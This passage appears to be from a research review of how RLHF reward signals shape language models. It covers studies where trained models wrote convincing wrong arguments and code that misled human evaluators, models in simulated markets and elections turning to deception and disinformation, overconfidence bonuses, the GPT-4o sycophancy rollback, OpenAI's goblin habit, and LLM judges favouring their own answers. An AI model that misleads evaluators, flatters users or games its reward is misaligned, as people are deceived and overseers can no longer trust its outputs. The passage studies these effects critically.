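| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
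|---|---|---|---|
| Change in human approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that evaluators accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three settings, but correctness barely changed. With the task-specific reward, evaluators misjudged 58.5% of the trained model's answers, more than the 50% expected from random guessing.

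The last row covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase can't come from a change in which questions it got wrong. This restriction leaves a small sample of roughly 100 questions per setting. The overall error rate rose for 71% to 90% of the evaluators, depending on the setting, so a few gullible people can't explain the result. A lack of effort can't explain it either, since evaluators spent at least as long on the model's answers after training as before.

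After training, the reading model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and its invented or selectively quoted evidence was more believable. Before training, its arguments sometimes contained contradictions that revealed the mistake. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read and had fewer of the obvious mistakes that evaluators looked for first. Its incorrect programs often passed the evaluators' own tests.

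As a control, Wen and colleagues trained the models on true correctness. The models became more accurate, and the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose much less than with the other rewards. The increase under those other rewards therefore came mainly from what the rewards measured rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

They also tested a method for detecting bad behaviour from a model's internal activity. It had worked almost perfectly on a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but on this programming model it was little better than guessing. This is probably because the model had learned to write programs that earned the reward, without being given a separate mode for misleading people.

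### Time limits and weak tests

Nobody can carefully read a 5,000-token passage, about 3,700 words, in three minutes. The readers used all their time both before and after training, so many of them probably judged the argument more than the passage. Wen and colleagues reply that real feedback is often more hurried, since anonymous users may spend about a minute on a comparison. That is a fair defence of the time limit as a model of public voting, but a weaker one for specialists who have hours and good tools.

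The errors could be found, since QuALITY's correct answers come from groups of readers who had no time limit. Wen and colleagues did not vary the evaluators' time limit, so we can't tell how much of the effect would remain with ten minutes or an hour.

The programming reward has a similar limitation. A policy rewarded for passing two easy tests will naturally do well with people who run two or three easy tests. This setup is realistic when nobody has written better tests. But a developer who had 34 tests for each problem would use them all, and the control run suggests that doing so would remove most of the harm.

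### A failed replication

The reading results have a more serious problem. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and reported that the policy saw only about the first 482 tokens of each story (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, 2026). In their check, GPT-4o classified 86% to 88% of these shortened stories as lacking enough information to determine the correct answer. The reward models saw only the question, the two options and the argument, not the story.

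A reward model without access to the story can hardly favour correct answers, except where the question itself reveals them. If correct and incorrect answers score alike, then under the optimal-policy formula, training doesn't change the odds of a correct answer. It still rewards anything that makes an argument sound better, so those features become more common. The original results fit this pattern. On questions with two options, accuracy with the general reward was about 52% before training and 50% after.

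Chandna and colleagues also found that the starting model chose option B 88.5% of the time. When they repeated the original training, the policy ended up giving the same letter for about 98% of questions. It usually couldn't work out the answer, so varying the letter would have gained it little.

Wen and colleagues told them that the limited information was deliberate, because real judges also can't check a long text in the time they have. This is reasonable to simulate, but their paper doesn't mention it. The paper also describes the training as a standard RLHF procedure, and a developer who noticed that the policy couldn't see the text would normally fix the problem.

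Chandna and colleagues then reran the version with the general reward, giving the full story to both the policy and the reward model. This required a newer model, Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts. They also had the policy give its reasons before its answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. (One of their training curves starts at 36%, so the size of the gain is less certain than the final level.)

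With the new model and prompts but the stories shortened again, accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the story explains most of the gain. But accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, so even the small decline in the original run depended on the older model or its prompts.

The rerun is good evidence that RLHF can improve accuracy on this task when the policy and the reward model have the information they need. It doesn't show how RLHF affects people's judgement, because Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study. Even if a model is right 72% of the time, its wrong answers could still have become more persuasive. The new prompts also describe a checker that marks whether each quotation appears in the story, which should reduce the reward for invented evidence. Developers could use a similar checker, but it is another difference from the original experiment.

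The original human measurements remain valid. People did accept many more wrong answers after the model was trained, in a setting where the reward could not distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. The programming result is now the better evidence that this can happen in less artificial conditions, although Chandna and colleagues found that about a third of the problem descriptions were cut short in that task too, and they did not rerun it. Programs also had to fit within 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, hard-to-read code. Both studies used small open models, and a stronger model might find the correct answer more often or defend a wrong one more skilfully.

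### Stated confidence

A model can claim to be certain of any answer, whereas an invented statistic has to suit the question. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) asked models to rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 10. On a set of common-sense questions, models without RLHF or DPO gave a wide range of ratings, while versions trained with either method mostly gave ratings near the top of the scale.

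To see whether the reward was responsible, the researchers took pairs of answers from RewardBench and added a line stating a random confidence level, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3). They tested ArmoRM, one of the reward models that nearly always chose bold text, and a DPO model used as its own implicit reward model. When two answers differed only in the confidence line, both models consistently scored the high-confidence version higher, whether the answer was the better or the worse one in its original pair.

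It is reasonable to favour high confidence when the answer is good, but a mistake to favour it just as consistently when the answer is bad. As with bold text, comparing identical answers can't show how large the bonus for confidence is, so Leng and colleagues attached low confidence to the better answer in each pair and high confidence to the worse one. Both models then chose the worse answer much more often, so the bonus was large enough to outweigh some real differences in quality.

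The reward models had probably seen few such lines in training, since preference data rarely includes stated confidence scores. They may have treated a high number as a sign of a good answer, like a high mark from a reviewer. A policy can get this bonus by writing a 9 or a 10 every time. Newer reward models still penalise hedged answers.

### Rewarding confidence only when the answer is good

Leng and colleagues proposed two corrections, neither of which needs new human labels. One, called PPO-M, changes the reward model before PPO begins. It makes four versions of each preference pair by adding high confidence ($h$) and low confidence ($l$) to both the preferred answer $y_w$ and the rejected answer $y_l$. It then trains the reward model further with this loss:

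$$-\log \sigma\big(r(y_w,h) - r(y_w,l)\big) \;-\; \log \sigma\big(r(y_l,l) - r(y_l,h)\big)$$

The loss falls when the reward model scores a preferred answer higher with a high-confidence line than with a low-confidence one, and does the reverse for a rejected answer. After this training, the reward model preferred low confidence on rejected answers and was about as good as before at choosing between answers with no confidence line.

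The other correction, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone and changes how PPO uses its score. The training program removes the confidence line, scores the rest of the answer to get $\hat r$, and compares this with a running average of recent scores, $\bar r$. With the stated confidence $s$ rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the final reward is

$$r = \hat r + 2\,(\hat r - \bar r)\,(s - 0.5)$$

Suppose the running average is 1. An answer that scores 2 earns 2.8 with a stated confidence of 0.9, but only 1.2 with a stated confidence of 0.1. An answer that scores 0 earns −0.8 at 0.9 confidence and 0.8 at 0.1. High stated confidence now reduces the reward for an answer that scores poorly.

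The researchers tested both corrections on Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B with six sets of questions. They mainly measured calibration error, the average gap between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy. Ordinary PPO generally made answers more accurate, but it also worsened calibration by encouraging false certainty. Both corrections reduced calibration error while keeping accuracy similar or improving it. For Llama on school maths problems, PPO-M lowered the error by 6.44 points and raised accuracy by 2.73 points compared with ordinary PPO.

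PPO-C still doesn't reward an honest statement of doubt. Its formula is linear in $s$, so the policy does best by stating full confidence when its expected score is above average and none when it is below. Stating 70% confidence in an answer that is 70% likely to be right therefore has no advantage. The running average also covers many prompts, so a mediocre answer could be treated as deserving confidence if that kind of prompt tends to score highly.

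Both corrections also rely on preferences to decide which answers are good. PPO-M uses the labels in the preference data, and PPO-C uses the reward model's score. If raters preferred a fluent wrong answer, PPO-M trains the reward model to favour high confidence in it. The corrections can therefore align a model's confidence with approval, but that confidence will match the truth only to the extent that approved answers are correct.

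### Competing for a simulated audience

Companies may also train models directly on sales or clicks from an audience that never tries to judge whether an answer is correct. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) simulated this with models that wrote product pitches, election messages and social media posts. A language model also played the customers, voters and readers.

| Setting | Gain with the audience | Changes in the text |
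|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Elections | 4.9% higher vote share | 22.3% more disinformation, 12.5% more populist rhetoric |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation, 16.3% more promotion of harmful behaviour |

This happened even when the models had explicit instructions to stay truthful. Such instructions compete with whatever behavior training has rewarded, and these models were rewarded for persuading their audience.

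The percentages for the text are relative increases, so they don't show how common the false claims were. An increase of 188.6% could mean a rise from 1% of posts to about 3%, or from 20% to about 58%. The figures also don't show that the false claims caused the extra sales or votes. A model could have learned a more vivid style that appealed to the audience and led to more exaggeration as a side effect.

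A simulated audience may also reward different things from a real one. Language models used as judges have their own stylistic biases, and a simulated customer never receives the product, so it can't discover that the pitch was false. Real customers can return the product and leave a bad review, which would make some kinds of deception less profitable. Voters and social media users often never learn that a claim was false, or learn it only long after they have voted or clicked.

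## Why ChatGPT began to mention goblins

Most of the experiments on length, formatting and persuasion used small models that researchers had trained to study a bias, but ChatGPT acquired a stylistic habit during ordinary product development. Starting with GPT-5.1 in late 2025, OpenAI's models increasingly used goblins, gremlins and other creatures as metaphors. Users reported phrases such as "because ovens are filthy little goblins", according to Mother Jones' *Sam Altman's ChatGPT Couldn't Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026). OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), published on 29 April, traces the habit to a reward for one of ChatGPT's optional personalities.

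### From complaints to a word count

After the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI began checking its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked for those words to be included. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

OpenAI gives only relative rates, which don't show how common the words were. The company did not find the level especially alarming at the time, which suggests the words were still rare.

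OpenAI acknowledges that the habit may be older than GPT-5.1. Ace Linguist (2026), a linguistics blog, dates it to GPT-4o and compares it to the humour of Tumblr, whose users often call themselves goblins. This is one user's impression from old chats, but the models must have occasionally mentioned goblins before the reward took effect, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model already produces.

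### Tracing the habit to a reward

With GPT-5.4, staff and users noticed a much larger increase. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, which was set by a system prompt (instructions the model reads before the user's message). The prompt for the "Nerdy" personality called for "playful use of language" and enjoyment of the world's strangeness. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, so mentions per response were about 78 times as common under Nerdy as elsewhere.

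OpenAI argues that an internet trend would have spread more evenly. That seems right, but a prompt that asks for playful language could produce creature metaphors even if nothing went wrong in training. Changes between model versions are more informative. PC Gamer's *Where the goblins came from* reports figures from an OpenAI chart comparing goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2.

| Personality | Change in goblin mentions |
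|---|---|
| Nerdy | +3,881% |
| Quirky | +737% |
| Friendly | +265% |
| Default | +64% |
| Efficient, Professional | fell |

Mentions under Nerdy rose about 40-fold. If the prompt was the same for both versions, training is the likely cause.

OpenAI's staff then used Codex, the company's coding agent, to examine answers the model had written during reinforcement learning. They compared answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same problem that contained neither word. The reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It tended to score the answers with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets they audited.

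As with the formatting tests, this percentage doesn't measure the size of the bonus. OpenAI doesn't give the number of datasets, but the smallest number that produces 76.2% is 21, with 16 of them favouring the creature words. Sixteen or more coin flips out of 21 come up heads about 1.3% of the time, so chance is an unlikely explanation even with so few datasets. It is a little more plausible than that figure suggests, because the staff picked this reward out of several for standing out.

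The comparison doesn't establish that the reward favoured the words themselves. An answer with a goblin metaphor is probably more playful throughout, and the reward was supposed to favour playful answers. Selecting for playfulness would then make goblins more common even if the word itself didn't raise the reward, as Hahm and colleagues found for other features that accompany better answers. Scoring the same answers with "goblin" replaced by a duller word would distinguish the two explanations, but OpenAI reports no such test.

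OpenAI's report also doesn't explain how the company computed the reward. Mother Jones attributes the high scores to human evaluators, but the report never mentions them. The reward could have come from a reward model trained on people's choices, or from an LLM judge given a description of the personality. If it came from an LLM judge, the preference for goblins may not reflect any person's preference.

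### How the habit left the Nerdy personality

The reward applied only to answers written under the Nerdy prompt, but a model uses the same weights for every prompt, so training it on one can change its answers under others. The optimal-policy formula doesn't predict this change because it treats each prompt separately.

To check for this, OpenAI tracked mentions during training, with and without the Nerdy prompt. As mentions rose with the prompt, they rose by nearly the same proportion without it. This is compatible with Nerdy's large share of all mentions. Suppose goblins start in 780 of every 100,000 Nerdy answers and 10 of every 100,000 others. If both rates triple, the Nerdy rate is still 78 times as high.

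The tracking result is harder to reconcile with the chart that PC Gamer reports, where goblin mentions rose 40-fold under Nerdy but by less than two-thirds under the default personality. The chart compares two released models, whereas the tracking followed one model during training, and OpenAI doesn't say which. Later training may have weakened the habit in the default personality. Most users saw a much smaller increase than Nerdy users did.

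The second route was the reuse of model answers as training data. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's usual procedure, which begins with supervised fine-tuning on ideal responses written by people or by existing models. If those responses include rewarded answers that mention goblins, the next model learns to mention them before reinforcement learning starts. When OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as tic words, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

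Reuse lets a small effect build up over several models. Suppose 1% of answers contain a tic, and each model's reward triples the odds. The first model ends up with the tic in 2.9% of its answers. If the second model starts by imitating the first and then trains on the same reward, it reaches 8.3%, and a third reaches 21%. As in iterative DPO, the KL penalty gives little protection because the reference policy changes each time. (Experiments in which models learn from their own graded writing involve a similar loop.)

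GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned creatures at a higher rate than GPT-5.4, even when GPT-5.4's Nerdy answers are excluded. The habit therefore no longer depended on the Nerdy prompt. It is unknown how much of it came from reused answers. Creature words were found in the fine-tuning data, so reused answers could have passed the habit on. But GPT-5.5 began training before OpenAI had found the cause, so the Nerdy reward may also have acted on it directly. Training a second copy without the creature examples would have separated the two effects, but the expense would be hard to justify for such a minor quirk.

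### A small-scale imitation

In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied how goblin mentions spread in small open models. They had Qwen3-4B answer general requests using the first sentence of the Nerdy prompt and an instruction to always include the word "goblin". They then trained models to imitate these answers under various system prompts, none of which contained that instruction.

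How far the habit spread to other prompts depended heavily on the prompt used in training. With the Nerdy sentence, the habit was mostly limited to that prompt, where goblins were 61.9 percentage points more common than under others. With "You are a helpful assistant", Qwen3-4B mentioned goblins in 56.0% of answers under the training prompt and 39.4% under other prompts. Zhao and colleagues explain the difference by supposing that models have a default persona that influences their answers under every prompt. Training under a prompt close to the default would change this persona, while training under a more unusual one would change something more local.

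On its own, the first result counts against OpenAI's account, because a prompt like Nerdy's should have confined the habit. But the researchers also tried training in two stages, first with no system prompt and then with a specific one. The table gives the share of answers that mention goblins, averaged over three choices of prompt for the second stage.

| Training | Under the second prompt | Under other prompts |
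|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| Second stage only | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| Both stages | 72.8% | 68.0% |

The second stage had almost no effect on a fresh model under other prompts. On a model that already mentioned goblins by default, it raised the rate under other prompts from 46.4% to 68.0%. ChatGPT may have resembled the second model, since its goblin mentions had already risen with GPT-5.1. The comparison is loose because the models in this experiment learned by imitating examples that all contained the word, while ChatGPT's habit grew out of a reward for something it rarely wrote.

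Zhao and colleagues also propose containing such habits by adding a KL penalty on the model's answers under its default prompt. In the "helpful assistant" experiment, this cut goblin mentions under other prompts from 39.4% to 4.5% and left them common under the training prompt (61.0%). A developer could in principle keep a whimsical personality this way without changing the default one. But the penalty only preserves the starting model's behaviour, so it wouldn't remove a habit inherited from fine-tuning data.

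### The fixes

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and creature mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. OpenAI also removed the reward from training and filtered out training data containing creature words. Together these changes address both routes, but they came too late for GPT-5.5.

Employees noticed the goblins as soon as they began testing GPT-5.5 in Codex. OpenAI responded by adding an instruction to Codex's prompt never to talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. The instruction appears twice in a prompt of more than 3,500 words, according to an Ars Technica report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Codex System Prompt Includes Explicit Directive To 'Never Talk About Goblins'*. PC Gamer calls this a band-aid, which is fair because the instruction doesn't change the model's weights. OpenAI's report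 includes a command for running Codex without the instruction.

The public found the instruction before OpenAI had explained it, and people began testing the models. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* (2026) quotes the best outside confirmation of the rise, a statement from Arena that creature words had become more common in its own traffic, where no such instruction applied. The post's own test mostly failed to reproduce the rise. Five models each answered a question about fantasy and adventure ten times without a system prompt. Only two of the 50 answers mentioned goblins, and neither came from GPT-5.5.

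The author took this as evidence that RLHF was not the cause, and linked to OpenAI's explanation when it appeared. The test was too small to support that conclusion. Even if GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins in one answer out of 20, a set of ten answers would contain no goblins about 60% of the time. Users had also been reporting goblins used as metaphors, and a short question about fantasy gives the model little reason to use such metaphors.

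Filtering by word works only for words that someone has already noticed. In *how an rl glitch accidentally transforms into internet culture*, Bogdanovici predicts that a model prevented from mentioning goblins will develop another stylistic marker. The article gives no evidence for this, but in Zhang and colleagues' formatting experiment, deleting the formatted examples didn't stop bold text and lists from spreading. Removing the Nerdy reward should help more than the filter does, though a new reward for another personality could cause a similar problem.

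Bogdanovici also complains that OpenAI doesn't say how much the prompt, the reward and the reused data each contributed to the effect. As of early October 2026, OpenAI does not appear to have published a follow-up, so there is no public measurement of whether the fixes worked in later models. ChatGPT's manner has kept changing. TechRadar's *ChatGPT has suddenly started dropping a lot more f-bombs lately* describes a rise in swearing in August 2026, but nobody has confirmed the cause, and it may have nothing to do with rewards.

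OpenAI doesn't report that the goblins made answers less correct, but it apparently didn't check. Calling a bug a gremlin doesn't make a debugging tip worse. The case is therefore strong evidence of amplification in a major product, but almost no evidence that style displaced substance. Under the Nerdy prompt, mentioning goblins may not count as reward hacking, because some users who chose that personality presumably enjoyed them.

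### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

A year earlier, another reward had changed ChatGPT's manner in a more harmful way. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions, so the update affected the substance of its advice as well as its tone. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

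OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. According to its longer explanation of 2 May, OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, alongside changes to memory and the freshness of the data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but the company's early assessment was that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

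A modest change in weights can do this. Suppose the primary signal scores a flattering answer 0.3 points below a frank one, and the thumbs signal scores it 0.5 points above. If the thumbs signal makes up a quarter of the total, the flattering answer scores 0.1 points lower overall. If it makes up half, the flattering answer scores 0.1 points higher, and training starts to amplify flattery instead of suppressing it. Shapira and colleagues' condition for sycophancy to grow depends on the sign of the gap in the same way. OpenAI did not publish its weights.

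The checks before launch missed the problem. Offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, but none of those used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy. In A/B tests, which give the new version to a small group of users, people seemed to like it. These tests were unlikely to reveal the problem because they measured much the same kind of approval as the new reward did.

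Some of OpenAI's expert testers had noticed the model felt slightly off, and some were worried about its tone and style, although none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI chose to rely on the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions and launched the update. Two days after the rollout finished, it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

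OpenAI could reverse the GPT-4o update quickly because it still had a version without the fault. It had no version of GPT-5.5 without the goblins, because the model's fine-tuning data already contained mentions of them.

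## Language models that grade their own writing

OpenAI's goblins spread partly because later models learned from earlier models' answers. Some training methods go further and let the model grade the answers it will learn from. A model that rates its own answers highly may be writing good answers, so researchers must compare its grades with an outside standard to measure self-preference.

### The gap between two grades

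Xu and colleagues did this mainly with translations into English. A translation loses 1 point for each minor error and 5 for each major one, so a perfect translation scores 0 and the worst possible score is −25. The model grades its own translations, and its bias is the average gap between its grades and the outside ones:

$$\text{Bias} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\hat s_i - s_i\right)$$

Here $\hat s_i$ is the model's grade for translation $i$ and $s_i$ is the outside grade. If the outside grades for three translations are −11, −6 and −16, and the model's grades are −5, −6 and −10, the gaps are 6, 0 and 6, and the bias is their average, 4. A second statistic, distance skewness, runs from 0 to 1 and detects lopsided errors that cancel out in the average.

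Human grading was expensive, so most of the outside grades came from BLEURT, a program that scores a translation by comparing it with a human one. A graduate student graded a sample as a check.

One Yoruba sentence in the study is about mice that used to be diabetic and no longer are. GPT-4 first translated it as "four rats without diabetes that have developed diabetes", and both the human grade and GPT-4's own grade were −11. After two revisions, the translation still contradicted itself: "Presently, we have four non-diabetic rats that have developed diabetes". The human grade was still −11, but GPT-4 now gave it a perfect 0. GPT-4's bias on this sentence, the gap between its grade and the human one, grew from 0 to 2 after the first revision and to 11 after the second.

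### Ten rounds of revision

In the full experiment, six models translated 100 sentences each from Yoruba, Javanese, Armenian and Igbo. Each model then listed the errors in each translation, revised it, and kept the revision only if it gave the revision a higher grade. The table shows the bias on Yoruba, using the graduate student's grades.

| Model | First translation | After ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
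| GPT-4 | 8.1 | 14.6 |
| Gemini | 9.6 | 17.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 19.6 | 21.9 |

The student found no measurable improvement in the translations of any of the three. Since no grade can exceed 0, GPT-3.5's final bias of 21.9 means that it gave nearly perfect grades to translations that deserved −21.9 or less on average, which is close to the lowest grade possible.

However, an automatic measure of fluency and understandability rose consistently for all three models, so someone who knew no Yoruba would probably have preferred the revised translations.

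Revision helped more on a task that was easier to check, which was writing a short text that included about 30 given concepts. Over five rounds, the share of GPT-3.5's texts that included all of them rose from about 2% to 20%, but its own estimate of its progress rose much faster. Bias also grew over the rounds on maths problems.

Xu and colleagues then replaced the models' self-criticism with feedback from InstructScore, a separate program that reports the location, type and severity of each error but doesn't supply a correction. The translations improved steadily, and the bias was much lower. GPT-4's sentence about the mice rose from −11 to −2 and then to −1 on the human scale.

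This was a generous test, because InstructScore could see the human translation. The test shows that the models could correct their mistakes when given accurate feedback. A second language model without the human translation might have missed the same errors.

### Picking the best of 32

The self-rewarding method that Yuan and colleagues proposed in 2024 uses this kind of grading during training. A model writes several candidate answers to each prompt, then acts as its own reward model by choosing the best one or ranking pairs of them. Training on those choices produces the next model.

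Xu and colleagues tested the selection step without the training. Three open models each wrote up to 32 translations of a Yoruba sentence and picked the one it graded highest. The table gives the bias on the translations they picked.

| Candidates | DeepSeek-MoE | Mixtral | LLaMA2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.8 | 12.4 | 8.8 |
| 4 | 16.1 | 10.1 | 14.1 |
| 8 | 16.7 | 13.0 | 19.8 |
| 16 | 18.0 | 16.9 | 20.7 |
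| 32 | 18.5 | 18.5 | 20.9 |

Bias grew with the number of candidates, apart from a dip for Mixtral at four. But a grader that makes random errors and has no self-preference would show the same pattern, because the answer with the highest grade tends to be one whose grade is too high. If all the candidates are equally good and the grades contain random errors with a standard deviation of 4 points, the top grade is too high by about 4 points on average with four candidates, and by about 8 with 32. Keeping a revision only when its grade improves also favors grades that are too high by chance.

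The figures for a single candidate can't come from selection, but they could come from general leniency, which the study didn't test for in these three models. It did test GPT-4, Gemini and GPT-3.5 for a preference for their own style. Each model graded 100 translations by an unrelated system, then paraphrased them and graded the paraphrases. GPT-4 and Gemini graded the unrelated system's translations too harshly, so those two weren't lenient with everyone. All three graded the paraphrases more generously relative to their quality, mainly because paraphrasing had made the translations worse and the models mistook the change for an improvement.

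### Do models recognise their own text?

A model might favour its own text because it recognises it. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, tested this with news summaries written by GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and people. They showed a model two summaries, one its own, and asked either which was better or which it had written. "Recognition" here means only that the model answers the authorship question correctly, which doesn't require it to have any notion of itself.

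GPT-4 identified its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 were less accurate, but training on examples from 500 articles raised both above 90%. Across the trained and untrained versions, a model's preference for its own summaries rose almost linearly with its ability to recognise them.

To check whether training in general was responsible, the researchers also trained models to pick summaries by length, vowel count or readability. These models fell on the same line, which rules out a quirk of the recognition training. But before training, Llama 2 reversed its preference 89% of the time when the two summaries swapped places, and GPT-3.5 did so 58% of the time. A model that always picks whichever summary comes first scores 50% on both questions. Any training that makes it look at the text instead could move both scores away from 50% together, which might explain why the models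 fell on the same line.

Prompts that attributed each summary to the wrong author gave more direct evidence. Given these prompts, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to preferring the summary labelled as their own, but only on one of the two news datasets. Llama 2 showed no clear effect on either. Panickssery and colleagues don't claim to have proved that recognition causes the preference.

### A taste for familiar wording

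A model can favour its own writing without recognising it if it favours predictable text in general. The usual measure of predictability is perplexity. A text has a perplexity of 4 for a given model if its words are, on average, as hard for that model to predict as a choice among four equally likely options. A model's own answers usually have low perplexity for that model, because it wrote them by choosing words to which it assigned high probability.

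Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared the verdicts of eight models with human votes from Chatbot Arena. They measured self-preference as the rate at which a judge agreed with people who preferred its own answer, minus the rate at which it agreed with people who preferred the other answer. GPT-4 agreed in 1,852 of 1,960 cases (94.5%) when people had preferred its answer, and in 118 of 278 (42.5%) when they had preferred the other one. The difference, 0.520, was the largest of the eight. Three models had negative values, so they tended to underrate their own answers.

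The researchers then grouped pairs of answers by the difference in perplexity. Most judges chose the more predictable answer more often, and four of the six judges tested this way preferred it more strongly than people did. At a given difference in perplexity, most judges chose their own answers about as often as they chose other models' answers. Wataoka and colleagues conclude that self-preference may be a preference for familiar text.

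This fits the evidence in *Verbalized Sampling* that people reward typical wording too. The explanation has gaps, though. The perplexity test left out GPT-4, which had the largest bias, because its word probabilities were unavailable. A 12-billion-parameter Open Assistant model, one of the four judges that favoured predictable text especially strongly, underrated its own answers. Human votes are also noisy, which would make people's preference for predictable text look weaker than the judges' even if the two were equally strong.

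*Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) tested the perplexity explanation on a different bias, the tendency of judges to favour answers in one language over another. The correlation between perplexity and preference was only about −0.3 to −0.4. At the same perplexity difference, the judge was more likely to choose an English answer over a Chinese one than over another English one. So judges can favour a kind of text for reasons other than its predictability.

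### Favouritism or poor judgement

A more basic problem with the figure of 0.520 for GPT-4 is that the same measure can show bias in a neutral judge. For example, a neutral judge might compare two models, one of which gives the better answer in 90% of pairs. Suppose the judge and the human voters each identify the better answer 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. When the voters choose the stronger model's answer, the judge agrees 89% of the time. When they choose the weaker model's answer, half of those votes are mistakes, so the judge agrees only 50% of the time. The measured bias would be the difference, 0.39. In the GPT-4 data, people preferred GPT-4's answer in 88% of the pairs, so much of its apparent bias may have come from writing better answers.

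*Beyond the Surface* (2025) proposes comparing a judge's score for its own answer with a "gold" judgement of that answer's quality, so that a deserved high score doesn't count as bias. But a judge can also overrate its own wrong answer because the question is too hard for it, and it might then overrate anyone's wrong answer to that question.

In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) separated the two possibilities. They took questions on which the judge's own answer was wrong or inferior and recorded the probability that the judge chose it over a better answer. They then replaced the judge's answer with another model's answer that had also lost to the better one, and asked the judge again. They counted only the difference between the two probabilities as self-preference.

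| Judge and task | Probability of choosing its own worse answer | Excess over another model's worse answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B, maths | 54.1% | +20.0 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B, maths | 32.9% | −4.7 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, general knowledge | 62.0% | +19.3 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, general knowledge | 53.9% | +2.8 |
| GPT-4, news summaries | 49.2% | −17.8 |
| GPT-3.5, news summaries | 46.8% | −22.2 |

Across 37,448 comparisons that reproduced four earlier studies, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference remained after this correction. In 44% of the experiments, the judge showed no self-preference or favoured the other model's answer. In the last two rows, which use one of the news datasets from Panickssery and colleagues, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were more likely to pick another model's inferior summary than their own. That result is less secure than the maths ones, because GPT-5 decided which summaries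 were inferior and GPT-4 had only 59 of them.

The average also hides real self-preference in some models. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the excess on general-knowledge questions rose steadily with size, from 2.8 points at 3 billion parameters to 19.3 at 72 billion. Xu and colleagues had found the opposite for LLaMA2, whose largest version was the most resistant to growing bias. Both results could be right if larger models make fewer grading errors overall but a larger share of those errors favours their own answers.

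The substituted answers may also have been wrong in less convincing ways than the judge's own. Roytburg and colleagues repeated the test using only substitutes that gave the same wrong answer as the judge, and got similar but less precise results.

### When every candidate has the same author

The kind of self-preference that distorts comparisons between different models would do no harm in self-rewarding training, where the same model writes all the candidates. If the model gives its own writing a bonus, every candidate gets that bonus. The optimal policy depends only on differences between the scores of answers to the same prompt, so the bonus cancels out.

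A preference for familiar wording doesn't cancel out, because some of a model's answers are more predictable to it than others. As with the typicality bonus in *Verbalized Sampling*, adding α times an answer's log-probability to its score gives an exponent of $1+\alpha/\beta$. If each round uses the current policy as both judge and reference, the exponent compounds to $(1+\alpha/\beta)^t$ after $t$ rounds. In the coffee-joke example, the model starts out telling the four jokes 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the time. If α is half of β, it tells the most common joke 47% of the time after one round and 67% after three. With the original model as judge throughout, the three-round figure would be 59%, because the judge's preferences wouldn't narrow along with the policy's output. This calculation is idealised, since real training rarely reaches the optimum in each round.

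A model that misunderstands a question may write a wrong answer and then grade it by the same misunderstanding. In Roytburg and colleagues' experiments, a judge that overrated everyone's wrong answers would not count as favouring its own, but a policy trained on its grades would still learn the mistakes.

### The self-confirming loop

*Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* measures what happens when a model learns maths from its own rewards. Most of the methods it examines have the model attempt each problem several times and reward the attempts that reach the most common answer, without asking the model for a grade. This works well when the model is usually right.

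Suppose that six of ten attempts give the wrong answer 12, three give the correct answer 15, and one gives 20. Majority voting rewards the six wrong attempts and none of the correct ones. The paper's noise measure is the average distance between the reward each attempt received and the reward it deserved:

$$\rho_{\text{noise}} = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\left|r_i - r_i^{*}\right|$$

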